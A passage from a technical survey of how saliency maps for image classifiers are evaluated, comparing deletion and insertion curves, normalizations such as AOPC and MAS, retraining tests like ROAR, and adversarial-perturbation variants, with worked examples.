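| Fur, snout, ear | 7, 3, 0, 0 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.27, 0.50 |
| Snout, fur, ear | 7, 4, 0, 0 | 0.88, 0.27, 0.27, 0.50 |

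A map that ranks the fur first has a better deletion area for the logit (2.17 against 2.50), but a map that ranks the snout first has a better deletion area for the probability (0.41 against 0.61). The fur is strong evidence for "dog" but doesn't help tell a dog from a cat.

Wang and Wang found the same conflict in real networks. They ran TRACE, their search for the best deletion order, once with probabilities and once with logits, and scored both orders on both outputs. On a ResNet-18 with zeros as the replacement, the order optimized for logits reached 79% of the best difference score for probabilities, and the order optimized for probabilities reached 76% of the best score for logits. Both orders still beat every existing attribution method on both outputs.

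The existing methods also change rank between probabilities and logits. On AlexNet with zeros, RISE ranks fifth of eight by probability and first by logit, and plain gradient saliency moves from sixth to second. The choice of output also affects how much the replacement value matters. The swap between IBA and RISE on AlexNet disappears with logits, where RISE leads under all three replacements. On ResNet-18, the ranking was stable with probabilities, but by logit IBA ranks first with zeros and fourth with the mean or blur. That change depends on a single entry, IBA's unusually high logit score with zeros (369, against 332 and 329).

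Softmax also compresses differences near the top of its range. If the gap between two logits falls from 10 to 5, the probability drops by less than 0.01, and if it falls from 5 to 0, the probability drops by almost 0.5. On a confidently classified image, a probability curve may therefore stay nearly flat while the network loses a lot of evidence.

Wang and Wang advise testers to choose the output that matches their goal. A tester can plot the logit to study what supports "dog", or the probability to study why the network chose "dog" over the alternatives. The saliency map should explain the same output that the curve plots, because a gradient map of the dog logit gives the cat's ear a score of zero no matter how much the ear affects the probability.

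Accuracy measures only whether the network's top class is correct. For one image the curve usually drops from 1 to 0 at a single step, so its area is roughly the share of the image that can be deleted before the prediction changes. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class probabilities of 0.90, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10 under one map, and 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.10 under another. The first map scores better on probability, with a lower area of 0.55 against 0.58, but the second scores better on accuracy because it changes the predicted class one step earlier. With a thousand classes, probability and accuracy can differ far more, since a class can remain the top class at a very low probability, as "washbasin" did at 0.04.

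### Shared scales and the average over images

Let A be the area under one map's deletion curve, h₀ the output on the intact image, hₙ the output on the fully replaced image, and R the area for the same image under random-order deletion. The table below lists the common normalizations. Its last two columns show whether each can change the ranking given by the plain area, assuming complete curves, a fixed replacement value and positive divisors.

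| Normalization | Formula | Reorders on one image | Reorders in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the original output | A / h₀ | No | Yes |
| Rescale between original and fully replaced outputs | (A − hₙ) / (h₀ − hₙ) | No | Yes |
| Subtract from the random-order area | R − A | No | No |
| Divide by the random-order area | A / R | No | Yes |
| AOPC | h₀ − mean reading | No | No |
| Normalized AOPC | (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | No | Yes |
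| Divide by the curve's own maximum | A / max h | Yes | Yes |
| Rescale by the curve's own extremes | (A − min h) / (max h − min h) | Yes | Yes |

On a single image, h₀, hₙ and R are the same for every map, so using them to rescale the area can't change which map does best. When the areas are averaged over images, subtraction still doesn't affect the ranking of methods, because it shifts every method's average by the same amount. Division can change the ranking because it changes how much each image counts toward the average.

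Suppose two methods, P and Q, explain two images, one of which the network classifies with much less confidence:

| | Original output | Deletion area, P | Deletion area, Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Image 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Mean area | | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| Mean after division by the original output | | 0.575 | 0.450 |

P has the better average on the raw areas because its lead on the first image (0.10) is larger than Q's lead on the second (0.07). Division multiplies the areas on the second image by five, which raises Q's lead there to 0.35 and gives Q the better average.

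Both averages are valid, but confident predictions dominate the raw one, while division gives a prediction of 0.2 the same weight as a prediction of 1.0. Division also magnifies chance errors, since an error of 0.01 in the second image's area becomes 0.05. Rescaling between the original and fully replaced outputs can be even worse. If those outputs are 0.30 and 0.28, the divisor is 0.02 and the image counts fifty times as much as it did in the raw average. If the fully replaced image scores above the original, the divisor is negative and the better map gets the worse score. Testers who use this rule have to exclude such images or set a minimum for the divisor, and they should report that choice with the results.

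Dividing logits by the original logit is harder to defend, because logits have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes a normalized area from 5/10 to 10/15. Rescaling between the logits for the original and fully replaced inputs avoids this, because the added constant cancels.

### Curves rescaled by their own extremes

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, divide each curve by its own highest reading. Unlike h₀ or R, that maximum depends on the map, so the rule can reverse a ranking even on one image. Take an image with an original output of 0.50:

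| | Readings | Area | Area after division by own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Map 2 | 0.50, 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Lower is better, so map 1 scores much better than map 2 on the plain area but worse after the division. Map 2 ranked a patch that counted against the class first, a serious error because the strongest evidence for the class should come first. Deleting that patch raised the curve's maximum to 0.90, which made every value after the division smaller than it would otherwise have been. Rescaling by both the minimum and the maximum gives the same result here because both curves end at zero.

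Normalizing an insertion curve by its peak can make a good saliency map look worse. If the map ranks the evidence for a class above distracting content, the class score may be higher for a partly restored image than for the full image, and this higher peak lowers the normalized area.

When a complete curve stays between h₀ and hₙ, its extremes are the shared endpoints and the problem does not arise. It can return when curves are stopped early. Suppose two truncated deletion curves have the values 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, 0.4, 0.1. The second is lower after both deletions, but rescaling each curve to run from 1 to 0 gives 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0.33, 0, so the first has the better area, 0.25 against 0.42.

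### Averaging curves or averaging areas

The trapezoid area is a weighted sum of the readings, so the area under the mean curve equals the mean of the areas if all images use the same steps and no curves or areas are rescaled. With rescaling, it matters whether averaging or rescaling comes first.

In the example with P and Q, the mean curves start at 0.6, the average of the two original outputs. Dividing the areas under the mean curves by 0.6 gives 0.458 for P and 0.483 for Q, so P still ranks ahead of Q. Dividing each image's curve before averaging, as Rieger and Hansen do in IROF, puts Q ahead. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, instead normalize after averaging, rescaling the mean probability curve by its own minimum and maximum. Both procedures produce a "normalized area", so readers can't tell from the term which images are weighted most heavily.

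Averaging the areas of individual images lets a paper also report how much they vary. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports means and standard deviations over 100 images per dataset for SAMP, a method that builds its map by searching for a good order in which to insert or delete pixels. On ImageNet, the mean deletion area is 0.154 for the basic version and 0.145 for the improved version, both with a standard deviation of 0.12. The standard error of each mean is therefore about 0.012, larger than the difference of 0.009 between the means, although comparing the two versions image by image could still detect a consistent difference.

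Their areas are also hard to interpret on their own. The improved version scores −0.899 for deletion on CIFAR-10 and 1.116 for insertion on ImageNet. The area under a probability curve must lie between 0 and 1, so these curves must plot logits or some rescaled output. For RISE on a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues give a deletion area of 0.282 and an insertion area of 0.849, while Petsiuk and colleagues reported 0.108 and 0.727 with the same architecture and the same kinds of replacement. These differences don't show that RISE became worse at deletion and better at insertion.

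### Comparing maps from different networks

Normalization matters most when the maps explain different networks. Jeanneret and colleagues designed HiT, a vision transformer whose class score is a sum of contributions from individual patches, so the network produces its own saliency map. To test whether such maps are better than those of other transformers, they had to compare curves from networks with different calibration. One network may assign a probability of 0.9 where another assigns 0.6. The deletion curve of the network with lower probabilities starts lower and tends to have a smaller area, regardless of the quality of its maps. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore rescale each mean curve to run between 0 and 1.

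Rescaling a curve fixes its endpoints but not its shape between them. Suppose two networks always predict the same classes, but the second network's logits are half as large. Removing the same patches reduces the gap between two logits from 4 to 2 to 0 in the first network, and from 2 to 1 to 0 in the second.

| | Probabilities | Area | Area rescaled by extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.98, 0.88, 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
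| Network 2 | 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Both networks use the picture in the same way, but the second looks about 0.1 better both before and after rescaling because softmax is nonlinear. If the tester plotted the difference between the logits instead, both rescaled curves would have the values 1, 0.5 and 0.

Jeanneret and colleagues do not normalize the areas when comparing maps within HiT. On ImageNet, HiT's own maps have insertion areas of 0.57 from a black starting image and 0.58 from a blurred one, against 0.49 and 0.53 for Grad-CAM. These figures are better evidence of the built-in maps' faithfulness than the comparison with other transformers is, because the network is the same.

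Random deletion provides another common scale for comparing networks. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compared three networks on CIFAR-10: an ordinary ResNet18, one trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network that carries uncertainty through its layers. Their accuracies on intact images were 84%, 70% and 68%, and networks trained on noise may also tolerate deleted pixels better. The paper therefore normalized each accuracy curve so that the curve for a random order always equals one.

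If the division is done step by step, which is the natural reading, the result differs from dividing the whole area by R. Suppose accuracy under random deletion is 0.8 at one step and 0.2 at a later one. One method scores 0.3 and 0.2 at those steps, and another scores 0.5 and 0.1, where lower is better. The plain averages, 0.25 and 0.30, favour the first method. After division, the averages are 0.69 and 0.56 and favour the second, because dividing gives the most weight to steps where accuracy under random deletion is already low.

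In this study, deletion and insertion still gave conflicting rankings after normalization. Grad-CAM ranked last or second to last of six methods by deletion on all three networks, but first by insertion on all three. Each test covered only 45% of the pixels, so the two curves shared no level of damage.

### Normalized AOPC

Even two perfectly calibrated networks can have different ranges of possible scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models that take four features, each equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models output 1.0, and in both cases the weights are exactly the right attributions. Deleting the most relevant features first lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so its AOPC (averaged here over the four deletions, excluding the intact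 input) is 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so its AOPC is 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it puts most of its weight on one feature.

Interactions between features also shift the range of possible AOPC values. In one example, a model that needs only one feature from each of two pairs can have an AOPC from 0.325 to 0.6, while a model that needs both features of each pair can have one from 0.65 to 0.925. The worst possible map of the second model therefore scores higher than the best possible map of the first.

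Normalized AOPC places a score within the range available for that model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

The lowest and highest values are taken over all possible deletion orders. The paper's displayed equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would put all scores between −1 and 0, but its algorithm correctly subtracts the lowest. With the algorithm's rule, the perfect maps of both linear models score 1 under MoRF and 0 under LeRF, where lower is better.

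An exact search has to consider every order of the features, so Edin and colleagues use it only for texts of up to 12 words. For longer texts they approximate both limits with beam search:

1. Start with an empty deletion order.
2. Extend every order kept so far by each feature it doesn't yet contain, and add up the drops in output.
3. Keep the B orders with the highest totals (or the lowest, for the lower limit) and discard the rest.
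4. Repeat until the orders contain all features.

A beam of B = 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but the AG-News articles needed 1,000. They suspect that some words in those articles matter only in combination, so a narrow beam discards the right orders before the combination is complete. With the small beam, a text of 512 tokens, the longest that BERT accepts, took about ten minutes. For an image cut into 49 patches, a beam of 5 would need about 12,000 runs of the network, which is feasible for a few hundred images. Using single pixels instead of patches would require billions of runs.

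The tests covered twelve language models and eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit on AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. The table gives Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after normalization on the longer texts.

| Dataset | Models, MoRF | Models, LeRF | Methods, MoRF | Methods, LeRF |
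|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods, except on SNLI under LeRF. A tau of 0.25 means that more than a third of model pairs changed order. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare models by unnormalized AOPC, and question the conclusions of all eleven.

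They also state that normalization leaves the ranking of methods within a model unchanged, but their tau of 0.81 means that nearly one pair of methods in ten swapped order. Such swaps can be expected, as in the example with P and Q, because the limits are the same for all methods on one text but differ between texts, so division changes each text's weight in the average.

The upper limit comes from a search for the order that does the most damage. On images, such a search, like TRACE, may partly find ways to confuse the network. A map may therefore score below the limit partly because it overlooked evidence and partly because it left out artefacts that no faithful map should include. A low normalized score on images doesn't distinguish between these causes.

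### Scores that the area never uses

A deletion or insertion curve discards the sizes of the saliency map's scores when it sorts the pixels, and normalizing the output cannot recover them. Gomez and colleagues sharpened one saliency map from a broad glow to a small bright spot, and its deletion and insertion areas did not change.

Two additions have been proposed, sparsity and a measure of calibration. Sparsity is the map's highest score divided by its mean, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. It describes how focused the map looks and is computed without the network, so a map with one random bright pixel would score extremely high. Calibration here means that a patch with twice the score should have twice the effect. Deletion correlation measures this as the linear correlation between each patch's score and the drop in output when that patch is removed, and insertion correlation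 uses the rise in output when the patch is restored.

On photographs of birds, the deletion correlation for six kinds of saliency map from a ResNet50 ranged from 0.31 to 0.57, with RISE highest. The insertion correlations were all slightly negative, between −0.12 and −0.04. Restoring the top patches of a blurred bird may barely raise the model's output until enough of the bird is visible. The largest rises would then come later, at patches with lower saliency scores.

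Correlation is a weak test of calibration because it ignores any constant added to the scores. In the four-patch example at the start, the output drops by 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. A map with scores of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 has a correlation of 0.997 with these drops, and the nearly flat map, with scores of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, has a correlation of 0.93. But the flat map's score for patch A is only 1.08 times its score for patch B, while the drop for A is 2.5 times the drop for B.

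### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, build the sizes of the scores into the curve. Let mₖ be the network's output after k steps, rescaled to run between 0 and 1, and let cₖ be the share of the map's total absolute score that belongs to the first k features. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) subtracts a penalty from the insertion curve and adds one to the deletion curve:

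MAS insertion = area under mₖ − |mₖ − cₖ|

MAS deletion = area under mₖ + |mₖ − (1 − cₖ)|

MAS also clips the penalized curves to the range from 0 to 1 and rescales them. The penalty is zero if the output changes in exact proportion to the scores of the restored or removed features. In the four-patch example, both maps have a deletion area of 0.287 without the penalty, after the output is rescaled. With the penalty, the map with the steep scores gets 0.341 and the flat one gets 0.475.

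Subtracting the penalty can also reverse a ranking. On a picture of a warplane, a variant of Integrated Gradients had an insertion area of 0.992 and guided backpropagation had 0.975. The variant's map was noisier, with many small scores spread over the background, and its penalty was 0.183, compared with 0.067 for guided backpropagation. The final scores were 0.809 for the variant and 0.908 for guided backpropagation.

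Such results occur because the formula doesn't depend on the output wherever the network's curve lies above the cumulative scores. There, mₖ − |mₖ − cₖ| equals cₖ. An area of 0.992 means that the network was close to its final output almost from the first step, so the score of 0.809 mostly reflects how concentrated the map is. The same happens in deletion wherever the output falls faster than the remaining share of the scores.

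This matters for the claim that MAS depends less on the replacement value. Walker and colleagues changed the usual replacements (blur for insertion, black for deletion) to random values or the dataset mean and measured the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings of three methods. These are the results for a ResNet-101 with random values, on ImageNet and on RESISC45, a collection of aerial photographs:

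| Test | ImageNet | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion, ordinary | 0.495 | 0.056 |
| Insertion, MAS | 0.554 | 0.160 |
| Deletion, ordinary | 0.369 | 0.131 |
| Deletion, MAS | 0.680 | 0.466 |
| Insertion minus deletion, ordinary | 0.600 | 0.131 |
| Insertion minus deletion, MAS | 0.660 | 0.296 |

MAS had the higher correlation in all 24 comparisons across two networks, two datasets and two new replacement values. The gain is clear for deletion but modest for insertion, and a correlation of 0.16 is close to no agreement. Part of the gain follows from the formula, because cₖ depends only on the map and so doesn't change with the replacement value.

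The choice of methods probably also helped. For the ResNet-101, Walker and colleagues picked plain gradients, the Integrated Gradients variant and guided backpropagation because their maps look very different. A score that depends on how a map looks should rank them consistently. On ImageNet, MAS ranked guided backpropagation first and plain gradients last. Guided backpropagation is the method that failed the random-weights check in *Restricting the Flow*, so a metric that consistently ranks it first may be scoring clean-looking maps above faithful ones.

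## Retraining the model or changing the perturbation

To compute an ordinary deletion curve, a tester runs an unchanged network on images unlike its training data, whatever replacement value, patch size or formula the tester picks. Some researchers instead retrain the network on edited images. Others train it on images with one missing patch and then delete only one patch at a time. Still others replace deletion with changes too small to see.

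### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, highest score first, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the edited training images.
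4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images. Lower is better, because it suggests that the deleted pixels were informative.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" retrains networks on images with 10% to 90% of their pixels replaced, training five networks for each share. A ResNet-50 with 76.7% accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. Retraining on images altered the same way raised accuracy to 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information about the class, but the original network couldn't use it.

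Gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order on three datasets, whatever share of pixels was removed. The new networks were more accurate without the pixels these methods ranked highest than without randomly chosen ones. SmoothGrad was no better. Only two variants clearly beat a random order: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

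### How negative scores leak the class

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute the problem to the sign of the scores. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of zebras and 100 of tigers, and stripes are visible on all the zebras but only 50 of the tigers. Stripes are better evidence for "zebra", so they may get positive scores in the zebra pictures and negative scores in the tiger pictures. ROAR then deletes the stripes from the zebras and leaves them on the tigers. This raises the proportion of striped animals that are tigers from one third to 100%, a pattern the new network can learn.

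Hooker and colleagues' results fit this diagnosis. Squaring the scores of the three basic methods, which puts strongly negative pixels near the top of the ranking, raised the methods slightly above random. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad improved far more, so the sign can't be the whole explanation.

The smoothness of a saliency map may also affect its ROAR score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of each image in a bird dataset and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they deleted random pixels and 28% when they deleted one random rectangle, although neither choice depends on the network. Blurring a saliency map can't add information about the network either, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, the variant that hides the mask. On a smaller scale, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying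 Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own method's maps brought them level with Grad-CAM under ROAR. Without retraining, gray or black replacements favour speckled maps. Retraining seems to replace that bias with one towards smooth maps.

### Keeping the top-ranked pixels

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels and deleting the rest, so that higher accuracy is better. In one version they retrain the network from scratch. In a cheaper one, KAFT-C, they freeze all layers except the last, which turns the network's features into class scores, and fine-tune that layer on 10% of the training images. The extended version of the paper (2025) gives these accuracies, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels replaced:

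| Test | Dataset | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (low is good) | MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| | STL-10 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| Keep and retrain (high is good) | MNIST | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| | STL-10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
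| KAFT-C (high is good) | MNIST | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| | STL-10 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

ROAR ranks the three methods differently on each dataset. Both tests that keep the top pixels always rank Integrated Gradients first, SmoothGrad second and the plain gradient third, although a few of the gaps could be due to chance. The table also supports the diagnosis about signs, because both ends of the gradient map's ranking are informative on CIFAR-10. A network trained on the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels reached 74.1%, and one trained on the highest-ranked tenth reached 72.6%, compared with only 63.3% for a random tenth.

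The steadier ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because keeping the top pixels also leaks the class. In the zebra example, the stripes would remain only in images of zebras, and this leak would raise a score that is supposed to be high. Cai and colleagues also judge the tests partly by whether Integrated Gradients ranks first, which they expect on theoretical grounds because it uses a reference image. The test replaces pixels with the same reference, and this match can itself give a method an advantage.

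In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) mixed increasing amounts of noise into a saliency map, so they knew the correct ranking in advance and didn't have to assume that any saliency method was best. For Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the versions almost exactly backwards, while keeping the top pixels and retraining ranked them perfectly. Keeping the top pixels without retraining also ranked them perfectly, so the removal order seems to explain the improvement.

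### A different network

The main objection to retraining is that the saliency map explains the original network, not the new one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

The argument is less helpful when accuracy doesn't drop. For example, a faithful map for the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow ranks the snow first. ROAR deletes the snow, and the new network learns to use the animals' faces instead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. Keeping the top pixels instead of deleting them gives this map a good score, but it may also give a good score to a map that highlights the faces, which the original network ignored. Both tests measure how useful the pixels are for learning the task, which can differ from how much the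 original network relied on them.

KAFT-C stays closer to the original network because the frozen layers compute the same features as before. It also requires much less training. Cai and colleagues report a 100-fold reduction compared with full retraining, based on using 10% of the data and 10% of the epochs (passes through the data). However, they ran 10 epochs instead of 30, 80 or 300, so by the same calculation the reduction was about 30-fold on MNIST and 300-fold on STL-10.

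Fine-tuning only the last layer probably still leaves much of the distribution shift, because the frozen layers process kinds of images that were absent from their training. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned this way reached 13.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with the 63.5% Hooker and colleagues obtained after full retraining.

The ranking of methods also changes between large networks. Cai and colleagues measured the area between two accuracy curves, one from KAFT-C and one from deleting the pixels with the largest absolute scores first. Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad on a ResNet-50 (21.5 to 9.6) but lost to it on a Swin transformer (3.3 to 14.4). To explain the loss, they suggest that gradients along the method's path saturate or cancel out, and they show maps with high scores on uninformative regions. This may be right, but they treat the low score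 as a flaw in the method, although they had taken its lead on the small datasets as evidence for the test.

### Deleting one patch from a prepared network

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, prepare the network once and use it for every attribution method. Their in-domain single-deletion score, IDSDS, works like this:

1. Divide each image into 16 patches.
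2. Fine-tune the network on the training set, replacing one random patch in half of the images.
3. For each test image, delete each patch on its own and record the drop in the logit of the correct class.
4. Add up the saliency map's scores within each patch.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, and average it over the images.

The test images now match the training images, and because the deleted patch is random during training, the network can't infer the class from the patch's position. Fine-tuning changed the network only a little. The ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, and its probability for the correct class moved by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

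The rankings of methods change very little when the perturbation changes. Hesse and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and the test with different replacement values, and the ranking with zeros correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random values and at 0.96 with the ranking for blur. Changing the number of patches from 16 to 4 or 64 gave correlations of 0.93 and 0.90, though with 64 patches most methods scored close to zero. They compared replacement values only on fine-tuned networks, so part of this stability may come from deleting a single large patch rather than from the fine-tuning.

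The table below shows ResNet-50 scores for the leading methods and some familiar ones. The last column gives scores from an ordinary incremental deletion test on the original network, where higher is also better.

| Method | IDSDS | Incremental deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform-noise reference | 0.255 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.537 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.196 | 0.162 |
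| RISE | 0.131 | 0.480 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.127 | 0.196 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.124 |

Even the best of these correlations is low. By comparison, BagNet-33, a network designed to make its class score easy to trace to small parts of the image, reached 0.797 with its own built-in maps.

IDSDS measures only how the output changes when one patch is removed and the rest stay. A map made by occlusion with the same patches, replacement value and fine-tuned network would score exactly 1, because it would consist of the same drops the test measures. The score also ignores the effect of removing patches together. In the photograph of two dogs and a leash, the leash is the only patch that lowers the output when removed alone. The Shapley values, which rank both dogs equally and above the leash, would therefore have a correlation of −1 with the drops, even though the prediction depends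 mostly on the dogs. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification because any readable explanation has to simplify the network somehow.

### Adversarial changes instead of deletion

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, leave the network alone and change the edit. They use the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to make adversarial examples. It computes how the network's loss, or error, changes with each pixel value, and moves every value one step in the direction that increases the loss:

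perturbed image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Nieradzik and colleagues compute an insertion curve whose replacement image is an adversarial copy of the original. With ε = 1/255, each value in an 8-bit image changes by just 1 out of 255, so the picture looks the same, but the network usually changes its prediction. They then restore the original pixels, highest score first, and record the probability of the class. A higher area under the curve is better.

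The evaluation covered 14 attribution methods, an edge detector and a random map on five convolutional networks and three datasets. SmoothGrad had the best average area (0.562), followed by plain gradients (0.544) and Grad-CAM++ (0.496). Integrated Gradients scored 0.488, the edge detector 0.315 and the random map 0.281.

Their case for reliability rests on three checks. First, with their method, the random map came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations of network and dataset. With insertion from a blurred image, each took that place in 12 combinations. With deletion, the random map came last in only two, and the edge detector came second to last in only three. Second, Kendall's tau between the 15 rankings averaged 0.466, against 0.432 for blurred insertion and 0.236 for deletion. Third, the probability rose or stayed level in 97% of the steps, compared with about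 65% for blurred insertion.

The first check is the most convincing. The average tau values include each ranking's perfect agreement with itself, and without those entries the new test's average is about 0.43. Much of the remaining agreement comes from the random map and the edge detector, which always rank in the last two places. Among the 14 real methods, tau is only about 0.25, so roughly 62% of pairs keep their order. The curves are also smooth partly by construction, because the attack selects each change to hurt the prediction, so undoing it should usually help.

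The linear model explains why gradients do so well. A perturbed pixel has the value bᵢ = xᵢ − ε × sign(wᵢ), so restoring it raises the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) = ε × |wᵢ|

The best possible order therefore follows the absolute gradient, regardless of the original pixel values. SmoothGrad and plain gradients, the two top methods, both estimate this gradient. The test measures which pixels the network is most sensitive to, while deletion measures how the output changes when the pixels' content is removed. The test also doesn't fully avoid distribution shift. An adversarial image has nearly the same colours as a real photograph, but its changes are selected because the network handles them badly.

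### Costs and new settings

| Test | Extra training | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR, or keep and retrain | A new network for every method, share of pixels and repeat | Training recipe, number of repeats |
| KAFT-C | The last layer, for every method, share and repeat | Amount of data, number of epochs, which layers to freeze |
| IDSDS | One fine-tuning per network and replacement value | Number of patches, training recipe |
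| Adversarial perturbation | None | Type of attack, ε, what to do when the attack fails |

Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 edited datasets. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs for eight methods, so its ROAR results cover CIFAR-10 but not ImageNet. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 for IDSDS takes about seven hours, after which each test image needs only 17 runs of the network. The adversarial test needs one gradient per image, plus the usual runs for a curve. Testers can skip images on which the attack fails or use a stronger attack. On chest X-rays, a stronger attack raised the success rate from 96% to 100% without changing the ranking. A larger ε makes the curves less smooth.

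SmoothGrad's results vary by test. Under ROAR it did no better than a random order, and often worse than a single gradient map. In Cai and colleagues' small experiments, which kept the top pixels, it beat the plain gradient every time. Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients cut the IDSDS score from 0.196 to 0.049, but SmoothGrad ranked first in the adversarial test. The studies used different networks and treated signs differently, which may explain some of the conflict. But a tester who replaces an ordinary deletion curve with one of these tests still has to decide what the saliency map is supposed to show.

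## Choosing and reporting the settings

No standard fixes the settings of a deletion or insertion curve, and recent papers choose differently:

| Test | Replacement value | Order and range | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learn to Rank*, main test | Black, mean and blur, averaged | Deletion and insertion, all pixels | Probability |
| *Learn to Rank*, second test | The same three, averaged | MoRF and LeRF | Accuracy |
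| *What Pixels Are Enough?*, pixel deletion | Mean | LeRF, 0 to 90% | Probability |
| *What Pixels Are Enough?*, ROAD | Noisy linear imputation | Top 10% or 20% of pixels kept | Probability |
| Kakati and Puhan | Mean, with blur as a check | MoRF and LeRF, steps of 10% | Logit |
| Jeanneret and colleagues | Black or blur | Insertion | Probability |

A setting can be unclear even when a paper reports it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* replaces pixels with the "channel-wise mean of the normalized input", which could be the average colour of the photograph or of the whole dataset.

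The paper introduces SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the network's output when the rest are replaced. It compares SEAMS with nine other methods on a vision transformer, using the same images and saliency maps for two tests, pixel deletion and ROAD with 10% of the pixels kept. SEAMS ranks first in both. LeGrad, a gradient method for transformers, falls from fourth under pixel deletion to eighth under ROAD, while Integrated Gradients rises from eighth to fourth. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is about 0.49. Both tests keep the top-ranked pixels longest, so the difference can't come from the removal order.

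*Learn to Rank* reports opposite rankings of two methods, MDA and TIS, under two evaluation protocols. For each image, MDA searches for patch scores that do well on deletion and insertion, while TIS scores patches by removing subsets of a transformer's tokens. In the main test, on a ViT-B/16 network, TIS leads on insertion minus deletion, 0.496 to 0.456. The second protocol comes from MDA's own code and uses black for deletion, a blur adapted to each image for insertion, and 5,000 images that the network classifies confidently. Under this protocol MDA leads, 0.624 to 0.565. In the main test TIS has the better insertion score with black, mean and ordinary blur alike, so the reversal probably comes from the adaptive blur or the choice of images.

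### Choosing settings to favour a method

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) treats the choice of settings as an adversarial attack on the evaluation. The attacker keeps the network, images and saliency maps fixed, and searches a list of accepted settings for the one that most favours a chosen method.

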